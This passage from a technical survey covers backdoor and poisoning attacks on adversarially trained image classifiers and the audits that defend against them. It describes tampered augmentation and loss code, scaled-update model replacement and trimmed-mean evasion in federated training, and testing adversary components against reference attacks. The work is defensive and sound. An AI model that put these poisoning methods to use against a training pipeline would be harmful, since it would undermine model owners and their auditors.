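In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), a backdoor that always worked after ordinary training worked at most 5% of the time after PGD training. The adversarially trained network also fit the poisoned examples poorly, and its robust training loss rose from 0.09 on clean data to 0.41 at the highest level of poisoning. A rise like this could alert an auditor who has a trusted run for comparison. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022), Gao, Wu and colleagues found that protection depends on which changes the training covers. Training on spatial distortions, for example,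 gave notable protection against small-patch triggers. By the same reasoning, training against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel is unlikely to stop a trigger that rotates the image by 45°, because the rotation changes many pixels by far more.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, tested a backdoor that survived, though it is not an attack on augmentation code. Their attacker poisons the data with a faint trigger resembling an adversarial perturbation, and uses access to the training process to weaken the neurons that respond most to the trigger.

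| CIFAR-10 network | Trigger success, ordinary training | Trigger success, adversarial training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | PGD accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 98.04% | 89.69% | 88.56% | 62.24% |
| VGG16 | 90.10% | 85.78% | 85.64% | 59.75% |
| DenseNet121 | 81.07% | 64.30% | 86.67% | 58.66% |

Adversarial training lowered trigger success by between 4 and 17 points in Xu and colleagues' figures, although they conclude that it has no such effect. Their ResNet18 results are also well above the 82% clean and 51% PGD-20 accuracy that Tao and colleagues measured for the same architecture at 8/255, which suggests a smaller budget or a weaker attack. A larger training budget might have reduced trigger success further. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can score well on both clean and robust accuracy and still contain a working backdoor.

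Robustness tests can also miss backdoors. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) attacked backdoored networks with PGD and found that most inputs were not close to the region that activates the backdoor. Failing to find adversarial examples that lead to a suspected target class therefore does not show that the model is clean.

A tampered adversary component could also plant a trigger itself by adding the same faint pattern to every image of one class. The labels would be correct, and the perturbations could stay within the budget. No published work has tested this attack in an adversarial training pipeline, but the direction ratio described earlier might reveal it, because a fixed pattern would rarely match the worst-case direction for each image. Averaging the perturbations for each class could also expose the pattern. These averages need to be compared with those from a trusted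 run, because Zhao and colleagues found that perturbations cluster by class even in untampered training.

### Matching the checks to the backdoors

| Backdoor | Labels after augmentation | Images after augmentation | Random parameters | Running time | Code review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation with changed label | Yes | Yes, if seen with the label | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| Generator with mismatched images | No | Yes | No | No | No |
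| Generator with correctly labelled images | No | Only if the trigger is visible | No | No | No |
| Manipulated AugMix weights | No | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulated batch order | No | No | Yes, in the sampling order | Probably | Yes, if it covers the storage and sampling code |
| Second task in the loss code | No | No | No | Only with a stable baseline | Yes |

Code outside the augmentation routine should use each image's dataset index to look up its stored label and compare that with the label the routine returns. CutMix needs a different test because it normally mixes two images' labels in proportion to the area each image covers. Trusted code can recompute that mixture and compare it with the routine's output.

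Someone should look at a random sample of augmented images from every class, along with their labels. A backdoor is often limited to one class, so a small sample from the whole dataset could miss it. This check matters more than code review when a generator supplies the images, because the backdoor would be in the generator's weights.

**Random parameters.** The pipeline should record the seed of its random number generator, so that trusted code can reproduce the batch order and augmentation settings exactly. Shumailov and colleagues also argue that developers should be able to show where the randomness used to select batches came from. Exact replay is more sensitive than comparing distributions, which could miss ten manipulated batches among the thousands in a full run. Nobody has measured how far the manipulated AugMix weights depart from normal ones. The settings can also be visibly unusual.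 Rance and colleagues used 20 chains per image, whereas AugMix normally uses three.

**Running time.** The pipeline should time each stage of each batch separately, because extra work can be hard to notice in the total time of adversarial training. The loss-code attack adds one forward and two backward passes to an attacked batch. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, the batch takes about 2.7 times as long in ordinary training but only about 15% longer in PGD-10 training. The 200 optimisation steps of the AugMix attack would be noticeable in either case. Augmentation code that uses a GPU for no documented reason is also worth checking, since it may be training a substitute model.

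A reviewer should question any augmentation code that changes labels, keeps information between batches or computes gradients, and any loss code that alters its inputs or runs the model a second time. Several of these studies report that their backdoors escaped published detection methods or automated code scanners, so a reviewer should still trace what happens to the images, labels and gradients when these tools find nothing.

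## Using data-poisoning defences

Data-poisoning defences try to produce a reliable model even if an attacker has altered some of the training examples. They usually assume that the attacker can supply data but cannot change the code. A team that suspects its pipeline may nevertheless try them early because many are available. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences alone.

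*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every backdoor defence rests on assumptions, stated or not. It assumes an attacker who can manipulate a small fraction of the training set, typically about 1%. Some papers state which attackers they exclude. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker can freely poison the dataset but cannot manipulate training. *RPP* (2026), which presents a poison detector with a mathematical guarantee, excludes attackers who control the training process as less realistic. In *Mithridates* (2023), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov exclude attacks on the supply chain and the training infrastructure, although they had published the loss-code backdoor three years earlier.

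A defence can still help against tampered code if it runs after the poison appears and the attacker doesn't control it.

### Screening the stored data

Screening removes suspicious examples before the final training run. The defender usually trains a preliminary model on the suspect data and looks for examples that it handles unusually. According to Hou and colleagues, the published methods look for four signs:

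- the example's activations, the values inside the network, fall in a separate cluster from the rest of its class;
- its loss drops unusually fast in the first few epochs;
- the model's decision depends on a very small part of the image;
- the prediction stays the same when the defender distorts the image or the model's weights.

The last three signs depend on the trigger being easier to learn than the normal features of a class. This is generally true when every triggered image gets the same label, but it was not true on CIFAR-10 when Hou and colleagues changed each triggered image's label to the next class or to a random one. Trigger success then stayed below clean accuracy for the first ten epochs. Their method collects extreme activations from all the hidden layers, divides the dataset into two clusters and treats the more stable cluster as poisoned.

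Attackers can also design poison to blend in with clean data. *TED-LaST* (2025) reports that such attacks defeat leading detectors, although its own detector kept a precision above 90% against the attacks tested.

Abad and colleagues ran about 3,000 experiments to see how well published defences work outside their original test conditions. Spectral Signatures, a screening method from 2018, did little to stop the attacks on CIFAR-100. Trigger success, averaged over several attacks and networks, was still 41.4% with 0.5% of the images poisoned and 95.3% with 20% poisoned. Metasift, which also runs before training, was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet, where it kept trigger success at or below 1% and clean accuracy between 66% and 80%. But on CIFAR-100 it left clean accuracy at only about 12%. The researchers used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that tuning would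 probably have improved several results.

Screening the stored images misses poison that the pipeline's own code creates, so a team could instead save a sample of batches after that code has run and screen those. This might work if the code poisons only a minority of images, because the rest provide a comparison. If the code alters every image, there is no clean group to compare with. A method that always divides the data into two clusters would still discard one, with no reason to think it was the worse one.

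### Discounting suspicious examples during training

Some defences train the model on the poisoned data but limit what it learns from the poison. Anti-backdoor learning, for instance, picks out the examples whose loss falls fastest in the first few epochs and later trains the model to unlearn them. When Abad and colleagues tested this defence on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was 79.9% without poison and 17.9% with 20% of the images poisoned. PDB, another defence of this kind, did better, with clean accuracy above 60% and trigger success between 21% and 37%, but it failed completely on ImageNet.

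These defences run inside the training loop, so they can respond to a trigger that augmentation code adds. But anti-backdoor learning needs a fixed set of bad examples to isolate, and tampered code can choose different images in each epoch. The defence also relies on the reported loss, which tampered loss code can falsify. If the adversary component makes every image easier, a fast-falling loss no longer distinguishes bad examples from the rest.

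Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that many defences require major changes to a pipeline. One slows training by a factor of 3 to 12, and another needs 1,000 models. They propose adjusting ordinary settings instead, such as the learning rate. An engineer first poisons a copy of the data with a trigger that is very easy to learn and covers 5–10% of each input, then finds the smallest share of poisoned examples needed for the model to learn it. A standard search then looks for settings that raise this share while keeping accuracy high. In their experiments, the search made models three to five times as resistant, with a small loss of accuracy.

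The measurement can help a team decide how much data to accept from one untrusted supplier. It offers little protection against tampered augmentation code, because whoever wrote the code can poison a larger share of the data.

### Strong augmentation

Ordinary cropping and flipping leave most triggers intact. CutMix, described earlier, can weaken the link between a trigger and the attacker's label, and so can mixup, which blends two whole images and their labels. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) found that CutMix greatly reduced a backdoor's success and raised validation accuracy by 9%.

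*DP-InstaHide* (2021) compares mixup and CutMix on CIFAR-10. When every image in the target class carried the trigger, CutMix reduced the trigger's success rate from 98.3% to 14.1%. Mixup helped when only some of those images carried the trigger, but not when all of them did. But CutMix can paste a complete trigger into a clean image, as *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2024) points out.

Strong augmentation can disrupt a trigger already in the data when it runs, including one from a tampered image generator, but it can't affect what the adversary component or the loss code adds later. If the augmentation code is itself suspect, the attacker may control the defence. In the experiments by Rance and colleagues described earlier, the augmentation CutMix was one of the transformations used as a trigger.

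### Voting among models trained on separate data

The defences above come without a guarantee. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a defence with a provable limit on the harm poisoning can do. It divides the training set into $k$ separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. A hash, a fixed calculation on the example itself, determines which part each example goes into. Adding or removing an example therefore changes only one part and at most one vote.

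If $n_c$ models vote for the winning class $c$ and $n_{c'}$ for another class $c'$, the result cannot change until the number of additions and removals exceeds

$$\bar\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c'\neq c}\,(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}_{c'<c})}{2} \right\rfloor$$

The term $\mathbb{1}_{c'<c}$ is 1 if class $c'$ has the lower number and so wins ties, and 0 otherwise. Suppose 60 of 100 models vote for "cat", 30 for "dog" and 10 for other classes, and that "cat" wins ties with "dog". The prediction is safe against 15 additions or removals, or against seven altered images, since each altered image counts as one removal and one addition.

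*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors. The voting models classify the triggered image like any other input, with the same limit on how much poisoned training examples can change the result. The guarantee doesn't help if the trigger would have fooled models trained on clean data.

On realistic images, the certified defences tolerate only a few changes to the training set. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result for at least half of the test images against more than 500 additions or removals on handwritten digits, but only nine on CIFAR-10. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) obtains much tighter guarantees by examining the individual models in the ensemble, and finds that a few robust models can do better than many weak ones.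 Its guarantees cover only changed labels, whereas an adversary component normally changes images.

### Why the guarantee fails when code alters every example

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The theorem counts an altered image as up to one removal and one addition, so a component that alters every image makes up to 100,000 changes, while the certificate covers nine. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) states that voting defences in general assume poisoned examples are few compared with the whole dataset.

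The theorem also assumes that the training procedure is fixed and that only the data can change. If all 100 models in the example use the same tampered component, the attacker has changed how every voting model is trained. The limit of 15 then does not guarantee anything about the outcome, even if the stored data are perfect.

The counting argument still works if the tampering affects only some of the models. If a team had ten independently written adversary components and used each to train ten of the 100 models, tampering with one component could change at most ten votes, which is fewer than 15. This extension would require a lot of resources, and each model would still learn from only a hundredth of the data.

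Some certificates allow changes to every training image, but only tiny ones. Levine and Feizi describe one whose largest reported guarantee covers a total Euclidean change of two pixels across 13,007 images of digits. Moving every pixel in those images by 8/255 would be a change of about 100 on the same scale.

An adversary component can also react to the model as it learns. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) explain in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* that earlier certificates assume an attacker who poisons the data once, before training. They derive bounds for an attacker who watches training and chooses each poisoned example in response. Their bounds assume that each example is poisoned with a fixed probability $q$ and otherwise comes from the clean data. So far they can compute the bounds efficiently only for estimating an average and for linear classifiers. A component that alters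 every example corresponds to $q = 1$. In the simplest version of their averaging problem, such an attacker could repeat one value until the estimate reached it.

### Adversarial training as a defence

Adversarial training itself protects a model against some poisoned data. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, studied attackers who make small changes to correctly labelled images so that the finished model does badly on clean ones. If the attacker moves each image $x$ by at most $\epsilon$ to $\hat{x}$, their first theorem implies

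$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, \hat{x}+\delta, y)\Big]$$

As in the earlier larger-budget argument, the search around the altered image includes the original image, so training that makes the right-hand side small also keeps the loss on clean images small.

They tested this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255. The figures are clean accuracy.

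| Training method | Unaltered data | Images moved towards a wrong class | Hypocritical perturbations | One random pattern per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.62% | 15.70% | 61.35% | 10.12% |
| Training on random noise | 94.26% | 17.32% | 63.36% | 27.56% |
| PGD training | 85.18% | 84.18% | 86.74% | 84.57% |

PGD training recovered almost all the accuracy it achieves on unaltered data. With noise, the protection almost disappeared against two of the three attacks, which suggests that the same would happen if a tampered component produced random perturbations of the full size. The theorem, like the larger-budget argument, assumes that the component finds the true maximum.

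The table also contains an early sign of the problem with hypocritical perturbations, which raised clean accuracy after PGD training from 85.18% to 86.74%. The 2022 follow-up by Tao and colleagues showed that robust accuracy falls at the same time. The 2021 theorem does not guarantee robust accuracy, and it does not cover attacks on the order of the data because it assumes that the pipeline shuffles the examples at random.

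The results from Zhu and colleagues described earlier show that a matching budget does not fully protect clean accuracy in practice. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes EntF, another method that challenges this protection by making images of different classes share features. The theorem still holds, but training may fail to reach a low worst-case loss on such data.

Backdoors can require an even larger budget. Gao and colleagues reduced the trigger's success rate to close to zero only with a budget of 16/255, at which clean accuracy was about 70%. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) adapts adversarial training to data poisoning and reports strong results against several attacks. But a team that adopts such a method depends even more on the integrity of its training code.

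### Attacks designed against adversarial training

In *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) altered the stored data but not the adversary component. Their targeted attack is meant to make the trained model assign a chosen wrong label to one chosen test image.

The attackers train their own robust model on clean data. They then adjust some training images so that the gradient on each resembles the gradient that would train the model to predict the wrong label. They also keep the loss on these images high, so the adversary component can raise it less and is less likely to disturb the poison.

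| Data and victim network | Share of images altered | Success of an attack made for ordinary training | Success of the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 4% | 0% | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.5% | 32.5% | 97.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG-11 | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |

The poison was crafted on a ResNet-18 and did not transfer to the other network when the target images were unperturbed. The attackers could also change each pixel by up to 16/255, while the victim trained with a budget of 2/255. When the attackers were limited to changes of 8/255, the attack did not always work on CIFAR-10. These results show that adversarial training with a small budget can be poisoned, but they provide little evidence about training at the usual 8/255.

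Clean and robust accuracy looked almost the same with and without the poison, since the attack targeted only one test image. The attack succeeded more often with longer training. In a test with one target and 1% of the images altered, it never succeeded after 40 epochs, succeeded in 62.5% of runs after 60, and always succeeded after 80. In the longer runs, robust accuracy on the test set had peaked and begun to fall, so choosing an earlier checkpoint may also reduce the risk of a successful attack.

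Zhang and colleagues designed a second attack to lower accuracy on all images. It places a visible sticker over 3% of every training image. The sticker can change a pixel by any amount, so a training budget of a few brightness levels per pixel does not cover it. They compared the attack with REM, an earlier method that adds faint noise of up to 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, on CIFAR-10.

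| Training budget | Unaltered data | REM noise | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 88.78%, 67.22% | 51.42%, 31.93% | 70.30%, 50.58% |
| 8/255 | 81.45%, 50.47% | 83.68%, 37.92% | 63.69%, 38.39% |
| 16/255 | 62.01%, 32.68% | 63.58%, 31.82% | 60.40%, 32.04% |

REM at a training budget of 8/255 is the most worrying case for an auditor because it raised clean accuracy by about two points while lowering robust accuracy by more than 12, much like the hypocritical perturbations in the 2022 experiments. The stickers did similar damage to robust accuracy, but anyone who looked at the images or at clean accuracy would notice them. A budget of 16/255 nearly removed the effect of both attacks but made the model much less accurate, even on unaltered data.

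### Robust aggregation in federated training

In federated training, the server receives only weight updates, so its defences have to work on those. Robust aggregation limits the influence of unusual updates. A trimmed mean sorts the participants' values for each weight, drops a fixed share from both ends and averages the rest. A median takes the middle value for each weight.

*Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) tests these methods against participants who try to remove a model's robustness. The paper calls the attack a backdoor, but it needs no trigger, because the finished model becomes vulnerable to ordinary adversarial examples.

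The simplest version replaces the whole model in one round. Let $G$ be the current shared model and $R$ a non-robust model that the attacker wants everyone to use. With 40 equally weighted participants, the attacker sends

$$U = G + 40\,(R - G)$$

The server divides the change by 40 when it averages the updates. If training has nearly converged, the honest participants send almost no change, and the new shared model is approximately $R$.

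| CIFAR-10 experiment | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Federated training without an adversary component | 85.3% | 0.6% |
| Federated adversarial training | 80.5% | 42.7% |
| The same, after one attacker replaces the model | 85.0% | 0.4% |
| One attacker, trimmed mean dropping 5% at each end | 81.1% | 42.3% |
| One attacker, median | 80.9% | 41.6% |

Robust accuracy here is accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack with a Euclidean budget of 4, so it isn't comparable with results at 8/255. Without a defence, one participant removed nearly all the robustness while clean accuracy rose. Both robust aggregation methods stopped the attack because that participant's update was far larger than the others.

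The single attacker already had the non-robust model $R$, trained separately by ordinary federated learning. Kim and colleagues call it unreasonable to assume this and show how a small group can make such a model from the shared robust one. The group first trains the robust model for five rounds on data in which half the images have PGD perturbations and are labelled with the wrong classes that those perturbations produce. Five more rounds on unperturbed images restore some clean accuracy. Even groups of one to five participants could remove the robustness, but larger groups had better clean accuracy because very small ones overfit to their own data.

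A group can also evade the trimmed mean by moving the shared model towards $R$ in small steps. The next table gives robust accuracy after 20 rounds of this attack. Clean accuracy stayed between 78% and 83% throughout.

| Attackers among 40 participants | Values dropped at each end | Trimmed mean | Hybrid defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.1% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 12.0% | 22.5% |
| 10 | 4 | 1.0% | 8.1% |
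| 10 | 8 | 12.1% | 23.7% |

Attackers always outnumbered the values dropped at each end, so some malicious values could survive even if all of them were extreme. Dropping more values might help, but in a CIFAR-100 test with 50 participants and ten values dropped at each end, ten attackers still reduced robustness somewhat by taking smaller steps.

The median remained largely effective until attackers made up more than half of the participants. But the server has to examine individual updates, which weakens the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide. The hybrid defence limits this exposure by using the median for only five of the network's 21 layers and a trimmed mean for the others. Kim and colleagues chose the five layers in which robust and non-robust models differ most. In a separate test, replacing these layers in a robust model with those from a non-robust one cut robust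 accuracy from 42.7% to 8.3%. The hybrid defence helped in every row of the table, but the model still lost almost half or more of its original robustness.

Robust aggregation can also discard honest participants' updates. When only 15 of the 40 participants had the computing power to create adversarial examples, their updates differed from everyone else's. Robustness was then 14% lower with the trimmed mean and 20% lower with the median than when all participants created the same proportion of adversarial examples.

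A server with its own test images could have detected these attacks by running PGD on the shared model after each round. Detecting the attacker in *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* would require a stronger test, because that attacker keeps the model's accuracy under ordinary PGD high.

### What each defence can still catch

None of these defences reliably detects a tampered adversary component that alters every example in a centralised run. They are still worth using against poisoned data, which inspecting the component's code would miss.

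| Defence | Place in the pipeline | What it can still catch |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Before training, on stored data; also on saved batches | A poisoned minority in the data; in saved batches, a trigger that tampered code adds to a minority of images |
| Discounting suspicious examples | Inside the training loop | Stored poison that the model learns unusually fast, if the reported loss is correct |
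| Strong augmentation | Between the data loader and the adversary component | Small patch triggers in stored or generated images, if the augmentation code is sound |
| Voting among separate models | Around the whole training process | A limited number of added, removed or altered examples, if the training code is sound |
| Adversarial training | In the adversary component and the weight update | Small changes to stored images, if the component is sound and its budget is large enough |
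| Trimmed mean | On the server, when it combines updates | A single oversized update |
| Median | On the server, when it combines updates | Oversized updates and most gradual attacks by a minority, if honest participants send similar updates |

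## Testing the adversary component and the trained model independently

Most data-poisoning defences look for damage in the data or the finished model. An auditor can also test the adversary component directly, because the inner problem it has to solve is well defined. If the auditor can use code the attacker never touched to find the right answer, or a good approximation to it, they can detect a weakened component by comparing its results with that answer.

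The auditor starts with the test that takes the least effort, giving the adversary component small problems with exact solutions. The auditor then compares the component with a separately obtained attack on the real network during training, and finally evaluates the finished model on another machine with different code. A failure at any stage is worth investigating before moving to the next, but passing an early stage does not make the later ones unnecessary.

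### Known-answer tests

For a linear classifier with two classes, the worst perturbation has an exact formula, so a correct component must reach it. Élie Goudout gives a general version in GitHub's *[FIX + Enhancement] FGM and PGD*, a proposed correction to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a widely used library of attacks. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss and the budget $\epsilon$ limits the $p$-norm of the perturbation, the best choice is

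$$\delta = \epsilon\left(\frac{|g|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q/p}\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

For the max norm, this is the FGSM step. For the Euclidean norm, it is a step along the gradient. For $p=1$, where the budget limits the total change, the formula puts the whole budget on the value with the largest gradient. In the linear example, with weights of 1, −0.5 and 0.25 and a budget of 0.1, a correct component lowers the margin by 0.175, 0.115 and 0.1 under these three norms.

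Goudout proposed the correction because, for $p=1$, ART spread the budget over all the values in proportion to their gradients. If that step kept the gradient's signs, it would lower the margin in the linear example by 0.075 instead of 0.1. The perturbation would have the right size and would raise the loss, so only a comparison with the exact answer would expose the error.

The test should compare each value of the returned input with the exact answer, because the mixed perturbation from the linear example would pass a test that checked only whether the loss rose. Useful test cases include both labels, positive and negative weights, several budgets, and pixels close to black or white. For instance, a pixel of value 3 can fall by only 3, so the correct result is 0, not −5.

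A sound component can fail the test because of the random start or the number of classes. With seven steps of 2 and a budget of 8, a pixel that starts more than 6 below its original value cannot reach the upper edge. This happens to one pixel in eight on average, and leaves the change in margin about 1.6% short of the maximum if the weights are of similar size. Turning off the random start or allowing ten steps of 2 prevents this. With three or more classes, the loss depends on several score differences at once, so the gradient's sign at the starting point may not give the worst perturbation, even for a linear model.

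Known-answer tests also catch mistakes in how a pipeline calls its attack library. In *Poor performance of ProjectedGradientDescentPyTorch on a simple model and dataset*, Tuyki reported that ART's PGD raised the loss only about half the time on a nearly linear problem, while a plain version always raised it. Tuyki suspected an error in the call.

Passing this test is weak evidence against deliberate tampering, because tampered code can recognise a toy model by its size or behave properly for the first few thousand calls. The loss-code backdoor described earlier could stay inactive until the loss was low. An auditor can make recognition harder by giving the linear model the same image size and interface as the real network and running the test inside a normal training job. The code could still count the weights, so the auditor also needs to test the component on the network it is meant to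 attack.

### Comparison with a reference attack

On a deep network, where no exact answer is available, the auditor uses a trusted attack as the standard. Let $x$ be an image as the component received it, $x_c$ the component's output and $x_r$ the output of the reference attack with the same budget. The component's share of the reference's loss increase is

$$s = \frac{\sum \big[L(\theta, x_c, y) - L(\theta, x, y)\big]}{\sum \big[L(\theta, x_r, y) - L(\theta, x, y)\big]}$$

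with both sums taken over the same images. In the linear example, the true worst case scores 100%, the mixed perturbation about 14% and the reversed one −91%. Random noise would score close to zero on average. A score well above 100% means that the reference is too weak for the job.

Adding up the increases before dividing avoids meaningless scores for single images, where the reference may barely raise the loss and the divisor would be near zero. But a total can hide a fault that affects only part of the data. If the component scored 14% on one class and 100% on the other nine, the overall score would still be about 91%, assuming the reference raised the loss equally on every class. The auditor should therefore also compute the score for each class.

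The weights should come from the running job, at several points between the first epoch and the last. The small sample of saved batches recommended earlier is enough for this. The auditor can run the reference attack on these records later, on another computer, without calling the component again. Tampered code then has no test to detect, because the auditor is checking output that the component produced during actual training.

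The component can be compared with two reference attacks. The first is an independent implementation of the documented method, and a sound component should score near 100% against it. Repeating this reference with different random starts shows how much variation to expect. The second is a much stronger attack, such as PGD-50 with several restarts. If the component matches the documented method but both fall far short of the stronger attack, the method has stopped working on this network, as happens in catastrophic overfitting. If the component falls short of the documented method, the fault is probably in the component's code.

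The strong reference need not use a lot of computation. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) noted that current practice recommends running PGD for up to thousands of steps per image. Their method stops PGD once the search starts to cycle through the same points, which reduces computation without changing the robustness estimate.

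A fair comparison also needs the same budget, the same unsmoothed loss and the same network mode (training or evaluation), because normalisation layers behave differently in each mode. Batch size can matter too. Redgrave and Crum (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, attacked four ordinary ImageNet classifiers with batches of 1 to 128 images. Euclidean PGD against one of these classifiers, InceptionV3, succeeded on 94.54% of images when it processed them one at a time and on 85.47% in batches of 128.

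In exact arithmetic, batch size would not affect these attacks. The usual code averages the loss over the batch, which divides each image's gradient by the batch size of 128, and Redgrave and Crum concluded that very small gradients are then lost to rounding. When the loss was summed instead, the attacks no longer weakened. With averaging, they weakened less under the max norm and more with 16-bit numbers. An auditor who ran the reference on single images at full precision might therefore wrongly conclude that a sound component is weak.

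### Choosing code for the reference attack

If the reference attack comes from the same library as the component, one change to that library weakens both, and the share stays near 100%. This can also happen without an attacker. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found the same fault in the PGD code of the four most-used attack libraries: CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6.

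PGD changes the image at every step, and an image that fools the model at step six may no longer fool it at step ten. All four libraries returned the last image regardless, so an evaluation counted the model as robust on an image where the attack had already succeeded. This happened on 23% and 33% of the images in two of the evaluations that Pintor and colleagues re-examined, both of models with erratic gradients. It did not happen with the ordinary adversarially trained network in the study, so the effect on a sound pipeline is probably small.

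In July 2026, the published PGD code in Torchattacks still had the fault and returned the last image. The tested releases of the other three libraries are several years old, so it is worth reading the code of the installed version. ARES, another attack library, has an option to keep the image with the highest loss found so far.

Packages with different names can contain the same code. *secml* (2019) describes a library that took many of its attacks from CleverHans. The PGD file in IRT SystemX's *Source code for advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans.projected_gradient_descent* is in a folder named after CleverHans, but a note at the top names a different repository as its source. An auditor therefore has to trace where the attack function itself came from.

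Honest implementations of the same attack can also give different results. The SecML-Torch tutorial *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks* runs PGD with identical settings through three backends: SecML-Torch's own code, Foolbox and AdvLib. In an attack meant to make an ordinary network classify images as dogs, SecML-Torch's code and AdvLib succeeded on all five test images, while Foolbox succeeded on one. Five images are too few to rank the libraries, and the tutorial doesn't explain the difference, but it cannot be due to chance because the attack had no random start.

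The broadest comparison comes from Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, who tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Each implementation could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Their score depends on the smallest perturbation with which an attack fools the model on each image. Let $\bar d_a$ be the average for one attack and $\bar d_*$ the average when every image gets the best result from any attack. Let $\epsilon_0$ be the size at which those best results fool the model on every image. For images the model originally classifies correctly, the score is equivalent to

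$$\frac{\epsilon_0 - \bar d_a}{\epsilon_0 - \bar d_*}$$

where any distance above $\epsilon_0$ counts as $\epsilon_0$. If $\epsilon_0$ is 10 brightness levels, the best average is 2 and an attack averages 4, its score is 75%.

APGD is the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size. On CIFAR-10, with a limit on the total change, its original code scored 90.9%, among the best results, while ART's version scored about 26%, among the worst. Under the max norm, the scores were 97.5% and 77.5%. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to ART's default of five restarts, compared with one in the original code. The restarts used up the allowed passes before the search reached smaller perturbations. Extra restarts would normally make an attack stronger if passes were unlimited, so the 26% score overstates how weak ART's version would be in an ordinary audit.

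The original code was not reliably better either. On ImageNet under the max norm, it scored 39.1%, while AdvLib's version, which used a different loss function by default, scored 97%. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) summarised the same 102 tests without adding new ones, and advised practitioners to audit an attack's code before using it.

The simplest way to get a reference attack may be to write one. PGD takes only a few dozen lines, and the auditor can run the same known-answer tests on the new code as on the adversary component. The new code will still rely on a library such as PyTorch to compute gradients. In the ByteDance dispute, former colleagues alleged that someone had edited PyTorch on the company's machines, so the reference attack should run on a clean installation elsewhere.

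### Evaluating the finished model elsewhere

The final evaluation tests the trained model that the organisation will use, without relying on the component's logs or the pipeline's validation code. The people who run it should have no role in the training pipeline and should take only the weights from the training machine. The network's definition should come from reviewed source code, and the test images from the dataset's publisher. The evaluators should first reproduce the model's clean accuracy. A difference of more than a few images usually means that the preprocessing is wrong, which would make any robust accuracy figure meaningless.

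*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) refers to a checklist that Carlini and other researchers published in 2019. In it, they advise evaluators to adapt attacks to the model, use several kinds of attack, and verify that each has converged. AutoAttack covers much of this advice.

Pintor and colleagues' results show why one gradient attack is not enough. They re-examined defences whose original evaluations were wrong, testing each on 100 images. The table gives each defence's robust accuracy under the original attack, under APGD with each of two losses, and under the attack as repaired by the researchers for that defence.

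| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, scale-free loss | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Detector of unusual inputs (TWS) | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Added rejection class (DNR) | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |

Each loss failed badly on a model that the other broke. Neither broke k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and so makes the gradients erratic. SecML-Torch's *Defeating Noisy Gradients* explains that this defence hides adversarial examples without removing them. The repaired attack averaged the gradient over 2,000 random points near the image. An attacker who controls the training or model code could try to hide adversarial examples in a similar way, and a fixed set of attacks might miss them.

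A large gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy can occur without tampering. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) studied TRADES, an adversarial training method that balances clean accuracy against stability under perturbation. With identical settings on CIFAR-100, gradient masking made PGD-10 accuracy much higher than AutoAttack accuracy for some random seeds but not others.

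Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, helps detect this. The RobustBench leaderboard flags an evaluation if Square Attack finds a lower robust accuracy than the gradient attacks. Pintor and colleagues caution that the flag will miss some faulty evaluations, since searching without gradients is harder and takes more computation.

### Indicators of attack failure

An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attack went wrong. Pintor and colleagues proposed six automatic checks to tell the two cases apart.

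| Indicator | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
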